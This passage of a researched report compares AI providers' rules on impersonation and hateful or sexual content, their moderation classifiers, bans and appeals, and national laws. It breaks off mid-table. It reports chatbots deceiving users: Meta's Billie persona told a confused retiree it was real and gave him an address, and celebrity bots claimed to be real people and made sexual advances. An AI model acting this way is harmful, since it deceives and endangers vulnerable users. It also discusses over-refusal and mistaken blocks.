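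None of the four providers prohibits a pupil from asking a chatbot to answer as Albert Einstein. She knows that he is dead and that she is talking to software. Meta's 100-year rule, however, would have kept a shared Einstein character off AI Studio until 2055. The most likely harm is that the chatbot invents a quotation and the pupil attributes it to Einstein in an essay, probably without meaning to deceive anyone.

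A woman might also give a chatbot her late grandfather's letters and ask it to reply in his style. She deceives nobody, so the clauses on deception don't apply. OpenAI's rules become relevant if she adds his photo or voice, since he can't consent and the company doesn't specify which relative could consent for him. If she used the imitation to telephone her grandmother, who has dementia and believes he is still alive, the deception would break all four providers' rules, however kind her motive. None of the clauses would help her brother if he found her private use of the imitation unbearable and wanted her to stop.

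A manager who has a chatbot write a condolence email and signs it herself isn't impersonating anyone. Google separately prohibits deceptively claiming that a human alone created something, but she doesn't claim that by signing. Two broader rules are SpaceXSI's ban on "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" and Anthropic's ban on submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", which fits coursework much better than office email. It would be absurd to enforce either against the manager. But if her assistant sends the email in her name without telling her, the assistant is impersonating her in the ordinary sense.

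An audiobook narrator who is losing her voice might let her publisher clone it. Her permission satisfies OpenAI's likeness rule. But for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, OpenAI requires both express consent to copy a real voice and a clear disclosure that the speech is AI-generated. Consent protects the narrator, but it wouldn't protect customers if the publisher phoned them using her cloned voice and they thought they were talking to her. The disclosure is there to protect those listeners.

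### Claiming to be human or licensed

Anthropic has the most explicit rule against chatbots that pose as people. It bans "bots that claim to be human" and requires operators to disclose the use of AI either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI's usage policy covers this only through its general ban on deceit, but the company's guidance for ChatGPT agent prohibits concealing the role of AI.

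OpenAI's policy of November 2026 is more specific about professional licences and forbids users to "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials". Users therefore may not present a chatbot as a doctor, even if its advice is sound. The same item restricts tools that give other people tailored advice in licensed fields. The October 2025 version, quoted by the American law firm Baker Donelson, restricted the "provision of tailored advice" in general. The current wording makes it clearer that the restriction is aimed at people who build or offer such tools, not at a tenant who asks about his own lease.

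Google prohibits misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health and law, but only if the aim is to deceive. Anthropic's ban on misrepresenting professional credentials appears in an item about forged documents. Meta's internal standards barred its chatbot from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend", according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). This rule limits how confident the advice sounds, but it doesn't prevent a chatbot from claiming to be a doctor.

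Character.AI has faced complaints about both kinds of claim. 404 Media quotes the two Texas families' lawsuit, which also objected to characters presented as a "trained psychotherapist" and alleged that the company had designed its disclaimers not to be seen. In January, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint that cites a Character.AI help page for users whose character has started talking "as if it were a real person behind the keyboard". The existence of this page suggests that some users are unsure whether they are talking to a person.

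### The persona that told a man it was real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with Wongbandue's family.

Meta itself had created the chatbot, Big sis Billie. It was one of 28 AI characters the company launched in 2023, many of them linked to celebrities, and it had the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted those characters within a year but kept a version of Billie on Facebook Messenger, with another woman's picture and the same opening lines. This version no longer looked like Jenner, so a rule on likeness would not have covered it.

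Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His first message to Billie was the letter T. The bot flirted with him, told him it had feelings for him and suggested meeting. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it answered. It then gave him an address in New York and a door code. On 25 March he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York, and died three days later from neck injuries.

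The chat had started with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to mark profiles as authentic, appeared next to her picture.

Meta's internal standards did not prohibit chatbots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet them. The company declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed this. It said that Billie "does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", which was true but did not address the man's question of whether she existed. Meta later removed the passages on romantic chats with children but kept those on romantic role-play with adults. Four months after the death, Horwitz found that Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting dates and assuring a tester that they were real.

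The fall was an accident, and no one can be sure that Wongbandue would have stayed at home if the bot had not claimed to be real. But his daughter thinks he probably would have. The transcript supports her view, because he asked for reassurance several times before he asked where Billie lived.

A notice at the start of the chat would arguably have satisfied Anthropic's disclosure requirement, but Billie's answers would still have broken the company's separate ban on convincing people that they are talking to a human. That ban matters more here because the notice may be many messages back when a confused user asks whether he is talking to a person, and he needs a true answer then.

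### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Later in August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of bots on Meta's services that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez. In several weeks of tests, the bots often insisted they were the real people, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet. One Swift bot offered to write "a love story" about the tester and a blonde singer. Some bots imitated child actors, including a 16-year-old.

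Users had made many of the bots, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parodies" of Taylor Swift. Meta described her bots as product tests. Those bots and some invented characters she had created had together received more than 10 million interactions from users.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters if it had labelled them as parodies. Some of the bots had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before the report appeared and declined to explain why. Several of these had the parody label, which is hard to reconcile with Stone's account of the rules.

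His account also differs from the AI Studio policy described in early 2025, under which a bot could not imitate a living person without consent. Either Meta had relaxed that policy by August or it was not applying it. In early 2025, NBC News had already found two dozen user-made characters that broke the rules, including bots of Swift, Justin Bieber and Adolf Hitler. Futurism quotes Meta as replying that it had removed the offending bots and was improving its detection. Meta claimed to review every bot before it went live, so the failure was probably in the review rather than the policy's wording.

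A celebrity's permission doesn't guarantee a faithful imitation. Meta's 2023 chatbot characters used celebrities' faces with their agreement but had different names and personalities, and a company representative compared the stars to actors playing a part. When Fortune (2023) asked the character with Tom Brady's face about its favourite snack from TB12, Brady's own brand, it seemed not to know what TB12 was and said it preferred pizza and wings.

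### Complaints from families and performers

On 2 October 2024, Drew Crecente received an alert about his daughter Jennifer, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Someone had used her name and yearbook photo to make a Character.AI chatbot. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that her father had never consented. According to the Latin Times, he complained to Character.AI and got an automated reply saying the company would review the matter. The company later removed the bot.

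He also wanted the company to block any further attempt to recreate her. The Daily Dot, which obtained his letter, found it unclear how Character.AI could do that. The company could easily block her name, but a user could misspell it or upload her photo under a different name. Removal after a complaint also depends on a relative finding the bot, and most people don't set up an alert for a dead child's name.

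Character.AI later restricted recognisable characters and figures more widely. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* suggests that the company may have wanted to limit its liability for impersonation and copyright infringement.

OpenAI faced a dispute over Sora, its video app, in October 2025. Users had made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent or payment, and the families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. also objected to videos of their relatives. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI then stopped allowing videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices. OpenAI announced its commitments jointly with Cranston, talent agencies and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA.

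In July 2026, Meta let people generate images of anyone with a public Instagram account by tagging the account in a prompt. The feature was on by default. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) reports that Creative Artists Agency, which represents many film stars, publicly asked Meta for better protection. SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out. Meta withdrew the tagging feature after three days, but Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* reports that a separate option for "remixing" other users' content stayed on by default. Clara Fulks, a digital-literacy consultant, told the site that Meta had not removed images people had already made.

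Another Meta tool gives the person depicted more control. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, people receive a notification when someone posts a video that features them, and they can delete both posted videos and drafts. This still leaves it to the person imitated to act after the video has been made.

In the most recent case, the adult performer Vanniall tested Muse, Meta's current AI, after fans told her they "practised" talking to her with chatbots. She posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Cole (2026) reports in *No One Is Like This* that Muse agreed to stay in character but refused to portray her as someone who never says no. It also declined to treat her professional work as a guide to what she would agree to in private. But it would create a "fictional" version identical to her, and with light prompting it went along with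 every sexual advance.

This was one determined tester, who was also the person imitated. Even so, Muse's distinction between the real woman and her "fictional" double was worthless. Muse would not invent the real woman's consent, but a fan who rehearsed with the double would be learning to expect that consent from her.

### Does a label make an imitation acceptable?

Deception explains most of what is wrong with ordinary impersonation. A customer who knows that the caller isn't from her bank won't hand over her money. On this view, clearly labeled impersonation isn't wrong, since no one is deceived, and requiring consent as well would do harm. A president could veto jokes about himself, and no one could ask an imitation Einstein questions. Google's clause follows this reasoning, as does Anthropic's exemption for disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

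Dawn reports that Meta's internal standards allowed Meta AI to write an article falsely claiming that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia, as long as it added a disclaimer that the claim was untrue.

Labels can fail because people crop them out of screenshots or because a bot contradicts its own label, as Billie did. Providers can help to address this. By March 2026 every Sora video had visible and invisible marks of its origin, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, and xAI forbids users to remove watermarks. A stranger who reposts a cropped clip may never have accepted xAI's terms, but better marks would still mean fewer people are fooled.

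Better labels would not have satisfied Cranston or Crecente. People who chatted with a bot of a girl murdered 18 years earlier probably didn't think she was alive, but her father still called the bot "patently offensive and harmful" in a letter. A label tells the audience that an imitation is fake, but it doesn't protect the person imitated, who may still lose income, privacy or dignity. The person may also be less safe. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that stars already have trouble with stalkers and that bots resembling them could encourage romantic attachments.

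Some companies accept in their own rules that disclosure is not always enough. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* warns creators that disclosing the use of AI "is not a free pass to impersonate a person", although the AI policy of its owner, Google, treats explicit disclosure as a defence. Even Meta, in its standards, did not rely on disclaimers for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift. It told staff that the chatbot should reject requests for naked pictures of her, and could answer a request for a topless picture with one of her holding an enormous fish.

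Satire also degrades people, often deliberately, which is a problem for this objection. A ban on labelled imitations that humiliate someone would mainly protect politicians. It helps to consider whether the imitation makes a point about the person. The comedian's speech makes one about how the president governs. Meta's Swift bots offered strangers her company without making any point about her, so it was hard to call them parodies. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, similarly told Reuters that the bots just used the stars' images and created nothing new.

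A disclosure rule therefore works well for commentary but badly for companions. A provider should also require a living person's consent before a character chats or flirts as them, as Meta's AI Studio rules apparently once did. Rules for dead people are harder to set, because a 100-year ban protects families like the Crecentes but also rules out Einstein. A provider could instead allow historical figures and remove a character whenever a close relative objects, as long as a human reads the complaint.

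## How providers detect violations and act on them

Providers train their models to refuse prohibited requests and run classifiers on prompts and answers. They also look for patterns across each account. They warn, limit or ban users who break the rules, and those users can usually appeal.

### Training the model to refuse

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company trains Claude on a constitution, a set of ethical principles, so that the model learns why some content is harmful instead of memorising a list of banned topics. Human trainers also review Claude's answers and reinforce the safer ones over thousands of rounds.

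This training is difficult because harmless and harmful requests can use mostly the same words. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions that could help someone commit violence, but to answer neutral questions asked for historical, educational or preventive reasons. A student who asks how a terrorist group chose its targets should get an answer that leaves out how the group built its bombs.

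Training makes a refusal likely but not certain. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Gemini can still generate harmful answers, especially when a user explicitly asks for them. Providers therefore add safety classifiers as a separate check.

### From a category to a score

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training. The company can run several at once, each to detect one kind of harm. If a classifier detects that someone may be generating spam, for example, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops Claude from answering. A user who gets a steered answer may not realise a classifier was involved.

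OpenAI offers a moderation tool free to developers and publishes its categories, so it is possible to follow how the tool works:

1. The tool scores a text or picture from 0 to 1 in up to 13 categories. A higher score means greater confidence that the content belongs in the category.
2. It converts each score into a yes or no, depending on whether the score is high enough.
3. It gives an overall flag if it classifies the content as potentially harmful.
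4. The developer decides whether to block the content, send it to a reviewer or do nothing.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the tool performed on text in each category. These are the six most relevant to hate, harassment and sexual content:

| Category | What it covers | Test result (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse or that promotes sexual services, but not sex education | 0.950 |
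| Sexual, minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | 0.872 |
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | 0.832 |
| Hate | Hate based on any of eight characteristics, such as race or religion | 0.790 |
| Hate, threatening | Hate that also includes violence or serious harm | 0.711 |
| Harassment, threatening | Harassment that also includes violence or serious harm | 0.637 |

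The test score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations the tool catches) across all possible thresholds. The tool scored lowest on threatening harassment, where a missed message could matter most. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which tends to be lower for rarer categories. The tests date from September 2024.

Under these definitions, twenty messages mocking a colleague's weight are harassment and not hate, because weight isn't one of the eight characteristics. If one of the messages threatened to hurt her, it would also fall in the threatening harassment category.

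A flag doesn't prove that anyone has broken OpenAI's rules. In the company's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The sexual category covers erotica about fictional adults, although OpenAI's usage policy has no clause against it. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals rather than block content automatically.

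Developers who want to set their own thresholds get little help. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks whether a sexual score of 50 percent means "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt". The thread also includes a request that OpenAI publish the score at which its moderation tool flags content. OpenAI warns that developers may have to recalibrate their thresholds because it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the tool.

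Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model writes it, but OpenAI's scores arrive only when the answer is complete. An operator that relies on these scores has to make users wait for the whole answer or accept that some will read a harmful one before the tool scores it.

### What operators may loosen

Google lets operators adjust its filters for each kind of content, within limits:

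| Content | Can an operator loosen the filter? |
|---|---|
| Harassment | Yes |
| Hate speech | Yes |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes |
| Dangerous content | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material | No |
| Sensitive personal information | No, on Google's business platform |

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons to the harms against which Gemini has permanent protections.

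For the adjustable categories, operators can turn the filter off or block content whose probability of being harmful is at least low, at least medium, or high. Google gives the example of a video game developer who might accept more dangerous content in the dialogue. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models' own training sufficient for most uses. An operator that keeps the default therefore relies on that training and the permanent protections.

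The prompt in one of Google's code samples tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every filter on its strictest setting, Google's system blocks the answer as harassment, even though Google defines harassment as abuse of "another individual" and the universe is not an individual. The answer scores 0.72 for probability and 0.31 for severity, both of which Google classes as medium. It would get through if the filter were set to block only high scores.

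The probability that text is unsafe can differ from the severity of the harm. Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". A filter might give the first sentence a higher probability of being unsafe, although the second describes a worse injury. A filter that uses only probability could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second. Google's business platform uses both scores by default when developers call the model from code, but its web console uses only probability.

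Operators that turn off one of Google's filters must still follow its rules. With the sexual content filter off, Google still bans pornography, and Gemini may still refuse to write it. Anthropic is less flexible, adjusting its real-time safeguards only for approved users in a few fields, such as cybersecurity.

### When moderation systems disagree

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared how seven systems scored hate speech. The systems included OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools, Google's Perspective API, and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the same phrases with the names of 125 groups. The systems often gave the same sentence markedly different scores, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others.

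Moderation systems sometimes disagree because they define hate speech differently. OpenAI's tool classifies hateful remarks about chess players as harassment because chess players aren't a protected group. A system with a broader definition could classify the same remarks as hate speech, and both would be working as intended. But definitions don't explain why systems treat some groups more consistently than others. An operator that switches moderation suppliers may therefore change what its users can say about some groups without changing its own rules.

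Bias in the training data is another cause. If most training sentences that mention a certain group are insults, a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. To counter this, OpenAI generated sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a real group or an object, such as a black blanket. It labeled the sentences about people hateful and those about objects safe. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's average result on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

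Two systems from the same company can also treat the same prompt differently. In the 2024 Future of Free Speech test, OpenAI's moderation service didn't flag most of the prompts that ChatGPT refused.

Tests in 2026 found both excessive and insufficient enforcement. The Oversight Board recorded refusals of political criticism, while ChatGPT kept treating some users as adults after they had claimed to be 13.

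### Why a blocked answer is not a violation

Anthropic states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. This is because a classifier scores the text, while many of the rules depend on facts outside it. For example, Anthropic allows people to test a computer system for weaknesses if they have the owner's authorisation. A hired tester and an intruder may type the same request, and a classifier that correctly recognises the subject may block both because it can't check whether either has authorisation.

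The statement also protects users when Anthropic sets a filter cautiously. The company can block doubtful requests in a dangerous field, and so refuse many harmless ones, without treating everyone it blocks as an offender. However, the words "by itself" allow a pattern of blocks to count as evidence. A novelist who is blocked once has little reason to worry about her account, but someone who asks for the same prohibited thing fifty times may have good reason to.

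Mistaken blocks seem to have had worse consequences on Grok. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that messages about child sexual abuse material had mistakenly locked some users out of their accounts, after xAI tightened its filters in response to the undressing scandal. Some users blamed a bug in a new feature. The report doesn't establish how many users were affected, but it illustrates the danger of letting a filter lock accounts as well as block answers.

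### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives one billion messages, and 1 in 10,000 breaks the rules. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other messages would flag 95,000 violations and about one million harmless messages.

1. There are 100,000 violating messages. The classifier catches 95,000 and misses 5,000.
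2. There are 999,900,000 innocent messages. The classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, or 999,900.
3. It flags 1,094,900 messages in total. Only 95,000 of these are violations, so fewer than 9 percent of the flags are right.

The result depends heavily on how common violations are. The next table applies the same classifier to a billion messages each time:

| Share of messages that violate the rules | Violations caught | Innocent messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
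|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500,000 | 990,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 999,900 | 9% |

If each flag in the last row came from a different account and the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten innocent users for every guilty one. Blocking a single answer based on such an unreliable flag may be tolerable, since an innocent user can rephrase the question or ignore the block. Closing an account is much harder to justify, because the user may lose paid access and years of conversations.

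Mistaken flags often recur because of what a user regularly works on. A crime novelist or a researcher who studies racist abuse may trigger the same classifier every day for the same innocent reason. Requiring several flags before a ban may not protect these users, although it would protect most users who are flagged at random, since few of them would be flagged repeatedly.

A second check works better. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95 percent of the real violations among the flagged messages and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent ones. The reviewer would then confirm 90,250 real violations and 9,999 innocent messages, so about 90 percent of the confirmed messages would be real violations. Reviewing every flag for one minute would take about 18,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people. If the billion messages arrived every day, the provider would need more than 3,000 reviewers,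 giving it a strong incentive to use software for the second check as well.

A match between an uploaded picture and the digital fingerprint of known abuse material is much more reliable evidence than a classifier's score. A mistake is unlikely, so a provider can reasonably act at once.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

| Provider | Published detection methods | Possible action | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
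| Google | Automated systems and human review | Notice, then restrictions for repeated violations | Link in the restriction notice |
| Anthropic | Classifiers, fingerprint matching and monitoring | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination | Form for banned users, email for warnings |
| OpenAI | Classifiers, reasoning models, fingerprint matching, blocklists, user reports and human review | Warning, limits on access or sharing, termination | Link in the notice, or a form |
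| SpaceXSI (xAI) | User reports | Action up to suspension or termination | None in its policy |

These are the methods and procedures each company describes in its policy or help pages, so xAI may do more than the table shows.

The companies require different levels of certainty before they act. Google notifies users when it has "confirmed" a violation and may restrict them if they repeat it. Anthropic may act if it suspects that a user "may have violated" its policy. OpenAI may withhold access if it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Google's wording is the most favourable to users, but its penalty can also be the broadest, because it may restrict the whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and photos.

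OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026) states that the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when it chooses a penalty. This is more detail than its terms of service give, but a user still can't predict whether a particular message will lead to a warning or a ban.

OpenAI gives the fullest account of how it reviews users. Software checks what people write and how they behave for signs of a violation, including patterns that appear only over a long conversation or several conversations. If it flags possible violence, trained staff examine the activity in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts, and it informs the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

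This review helps staff interpret the stalker's innocent-looking message about a parked car, because they can read the thirty-nine messages before it. But it also means employees may read private conversations. Klyman warns that enforcement often requires close monitoring, which can lead to privacy breaches if a company protects the data badly. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access, work on secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality.

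A warning is the mildest penalty. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* calls it "a notice, not an immediate suspension", although continued violations may lead to a permanent ban. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent the warnings in 2024. Staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a ban, and people also handled appeals. That arrangement avoided the worst effects of false alarms, but OpenAI now says only that its staff "may review flagged content".

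Anthropic sets thresholds for violations across a developer's entire account, so a business such as an online shop could receive a warning because of a few abusive customers. To prevent this, Anthropic encourages developers to send it a scrambled identifier for each user, so it can trace violations to one person without learning who that is. It also advises developers to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review.

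People who appeal an Anthropic ban must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Banned users can still delete their accounts and usually export their data, though the violation may limit what they can retrieve. OpenAI asks people who appeal to include any dates when someone else may have had access to the account, in case that person caused the violation. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to action.

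Users can also report violations, but they may hear nothing back. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, submitted 20 reports through OpenAI's form for harmful content, and got no response to 19 of them. Someone at OpenAI may still have read those reports, since the company promises to tell people the outcome only "as appropriate".

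### What the published figures show

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Its next report says it banned 11.4 million in the following six months, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026). Two earlier reports cover the two periods before July 2025 (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
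| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic publishes the number of bans it overturns, but not how often appeals succeed. It overturned 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024, or about 4 percent of the appeals from that period, and 1,700 in the second half of 2025, or about 3 percent. In the first half of 2026 it overturned 42,000, or nearly 11 percent of 398,000 appeals. These rates are approximate because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than the one in which it arrived. Its help page also warns of slow replies, so some of the 398,000 appeals may have been undecided when it counted.

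The rise to 11 percent suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, though it may also have become more willing to admit them. If 11 percent of all the bans in that half-year were wrong, about 1.2 million people would have lost an account unfairly. The true share could be lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, or higher if many innocent users gave up without appealing.

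Most importantly, the figures don't give the reason for each ban. They also include accounts that Anthropic closed for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. Readers therefore can't tell from the totals how often Anthropic enforces its rules on hate, harassment or sexual content, or which kind of violation caused the increase.

The figures also don't show how many people were banned, because one spammer can use software to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic bans such automated sign-ups. The latest total averages about 63,000 bans a day, so software probably made most of the decisions, but Anthropic doesn't publish the share made by software. It also doesn't publish the number of warnings or an estimate of the violations it missed.

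OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but no total for banned accounts or appeals. Its separate data for the European Union are easy to misread. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions, although warned users keep access, and may count several actions against one piece of content.

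More data should follow. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that ChatGPT is now classed as a very large service, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that such services must report twice a year instead of once.

Online platforms in the EU reverse far more of their contested decisions than Anthropic does. Agence Europe reports that the platforms overturned 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged over two years. Most of Anthropic's bans may be easier to defend, since a fake account is less open to dispute than an offensive post, but nobody outside the company can check this without the reasons for the bans.

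### Why rules on downloadable models are hard to enforce

Almost all these measures depend on the provider running the model. Someone who downloads a model gets the refusals it learned in training but not the classifiers that run on the developer's servers, and the developer can't take back the copy.

Many people use downloadable models through a cloud company, which could monitor how they use them. But that company has its own policy, and Klyman points out that it would need separate systems to enforce each developer's rules. It could apply the strictest rule from any developer to every model, but customers would then lose uses that most developers allow. In 2024 Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, have had trouble enforcing even their own rules across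 thousands of models.

The licence is also a weak basis for legal action. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model. Klyman also cites an argument that people who pass a model on have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and that the developer can't sue that user either. The restrictions may not carry over to other software that uses the model's output.

The rules still have some effect on users as well as companies. Klyman notes that most users have no interest in generating prohibited content and may follow a policy even if nobody enforces it. The rules are least effective against a person who wants to make such material in private and doesn't care about the licence.

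## How national law changes the rules

Providers write one acceptable-use policy for users in many countries, whose laws differ on what people may write, draw or imitate. A provider can address this by banning whatever is illegal where the user is. SpaceXSI, for example, forbids generating or distributing content that is "illegal or prohibited under the applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction". This rule brings in the criminal law of every country where people use Grok, but it doesn't specify which jurisdiction is relevant. If a German tourist in Texas uses Grok to write a leaflet for a rally in Berlin, the relevant jurisdiction could be Texas or Germany.

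A company can instead apply one rule worldwide, set near the strictest national standard or at the standard of its home country. Anthropic applies a strict worldwide rule when it defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction." OpenAI's ban on "hate-based violence" is closer to a home-country standard, since American law also doesn't prohibit most hateful opinions, though OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason.

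Most companies combine their own rules with local law. The Oversight Board found that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local law. The companies' own rules therefore set a minimum, and local law can add further restrictions.

Governments also regulate the policies themselves. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but doesn't require them to enforce those policies. China's rules of July 2023 go further, requiring providers to warn people who use a chatbot for illegal activities, limit their access or suspend their service. American companies can choose whether to suspend such users.

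### Hateful speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most hateful speech from government punishment. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. It may also punish threats, but there is no general exception for hate. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private company such as Google can forbid insults that Congress couldn't.

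German law is much stricter. Section 130 of the criminal code punishes speech that could disturb the public peace if it incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, calls for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or attacks its members' human dignity by maliciously degrading them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section also covers Holocaust denial and producing certain hateful material to distribute it. Other EU countries have their own versions because a 2008 EU decision requires them all to criminalise public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race and religion.

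The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, leaves it to other EU laws and national laws to define illegal content, including hate speech. It requires online services to handle reports of such content. Very large services, which now include ChatGPT, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" to society. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

*AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, warns that companies may suppress lawful political content to avoid such penalties. That is a reasonable concern about a vague duty, but there is little sign of such suppression so far. In the think tank's own tests, chatbots refused fewer controversial requests in 2025 than in 2024. The tests came before the strictest duties applied to ChatGPT, so a later test would be more informative.

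China regulates hate as one of many safety risks that AI developers must prohibit. According to Klyman, official guidance of February 2024 lists 31 such risks, including subverting state power, endangering national security and spreading "false and harmful information". The list also includes discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex. The guidance has providers test their models on sample questions. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The second threshold limits over-refusal, which neither American nor German law does. A national standard replaced the guidance in November 2025.

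### One pamphlet in three countries

A user wants a pamphlet to hand out at a railway station. It would call Muslim immigrants parasites and say the country would be healthier without them, but it wouldn't threaten anyone or call for violence.

In the United States the pamphlet is lawful, so only the provider's own rules can prohibit it. Google's ban on hate speech covers it, and Anthropic's ban on promoting hateful behaviour probably does. OpenAI's clause on hate-based violence doesn't clearly apply, and xAI has no clause on hate.

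The same words are probably a crime in Germany, because calling people parasites denies their equal worth as human beings. The user could commit an offence just by producing the pamphlet for distribution. xAI's clause on local law prohibits the request there, although the company's list of banned content is the same. A pamphlet that argued for less immigration without degrading anyone would be lawful in both countries.

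OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a user there would more likely ask a Chinese service such as DeepSeek, whose terms ban hateful content. The pamphlet also falls under the official list's items on discrimination, and the provider may have to act against the user's account as well as refuse the request.

If the pamphlet attacked the Communist Party instead of a religious minority, it would be lawful political speech in the United States and Germany, but in China it could count as subverting state power. China's list of prohibited content therefore protects the government from criticism as well as religious minorities from abuse.

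A well-trained chatbot might refuse to write the original pamphlet in all three countries, since models learn to avoid dehumanising language wherever the user is. The law would then make little difference to the answer. It matters more if the chatbot complies. The German user could be prosecuted, and the Chinese provider could be in trouble with its regulator. In the United States, the most likely penalty is a closed account.

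### Intimate images

American, British and EU lawmakers have all acted against non-consensual intimate images, but they target different steps between the request and the published picture.

| Conduct | US Take It Down Act | United Kingdom | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
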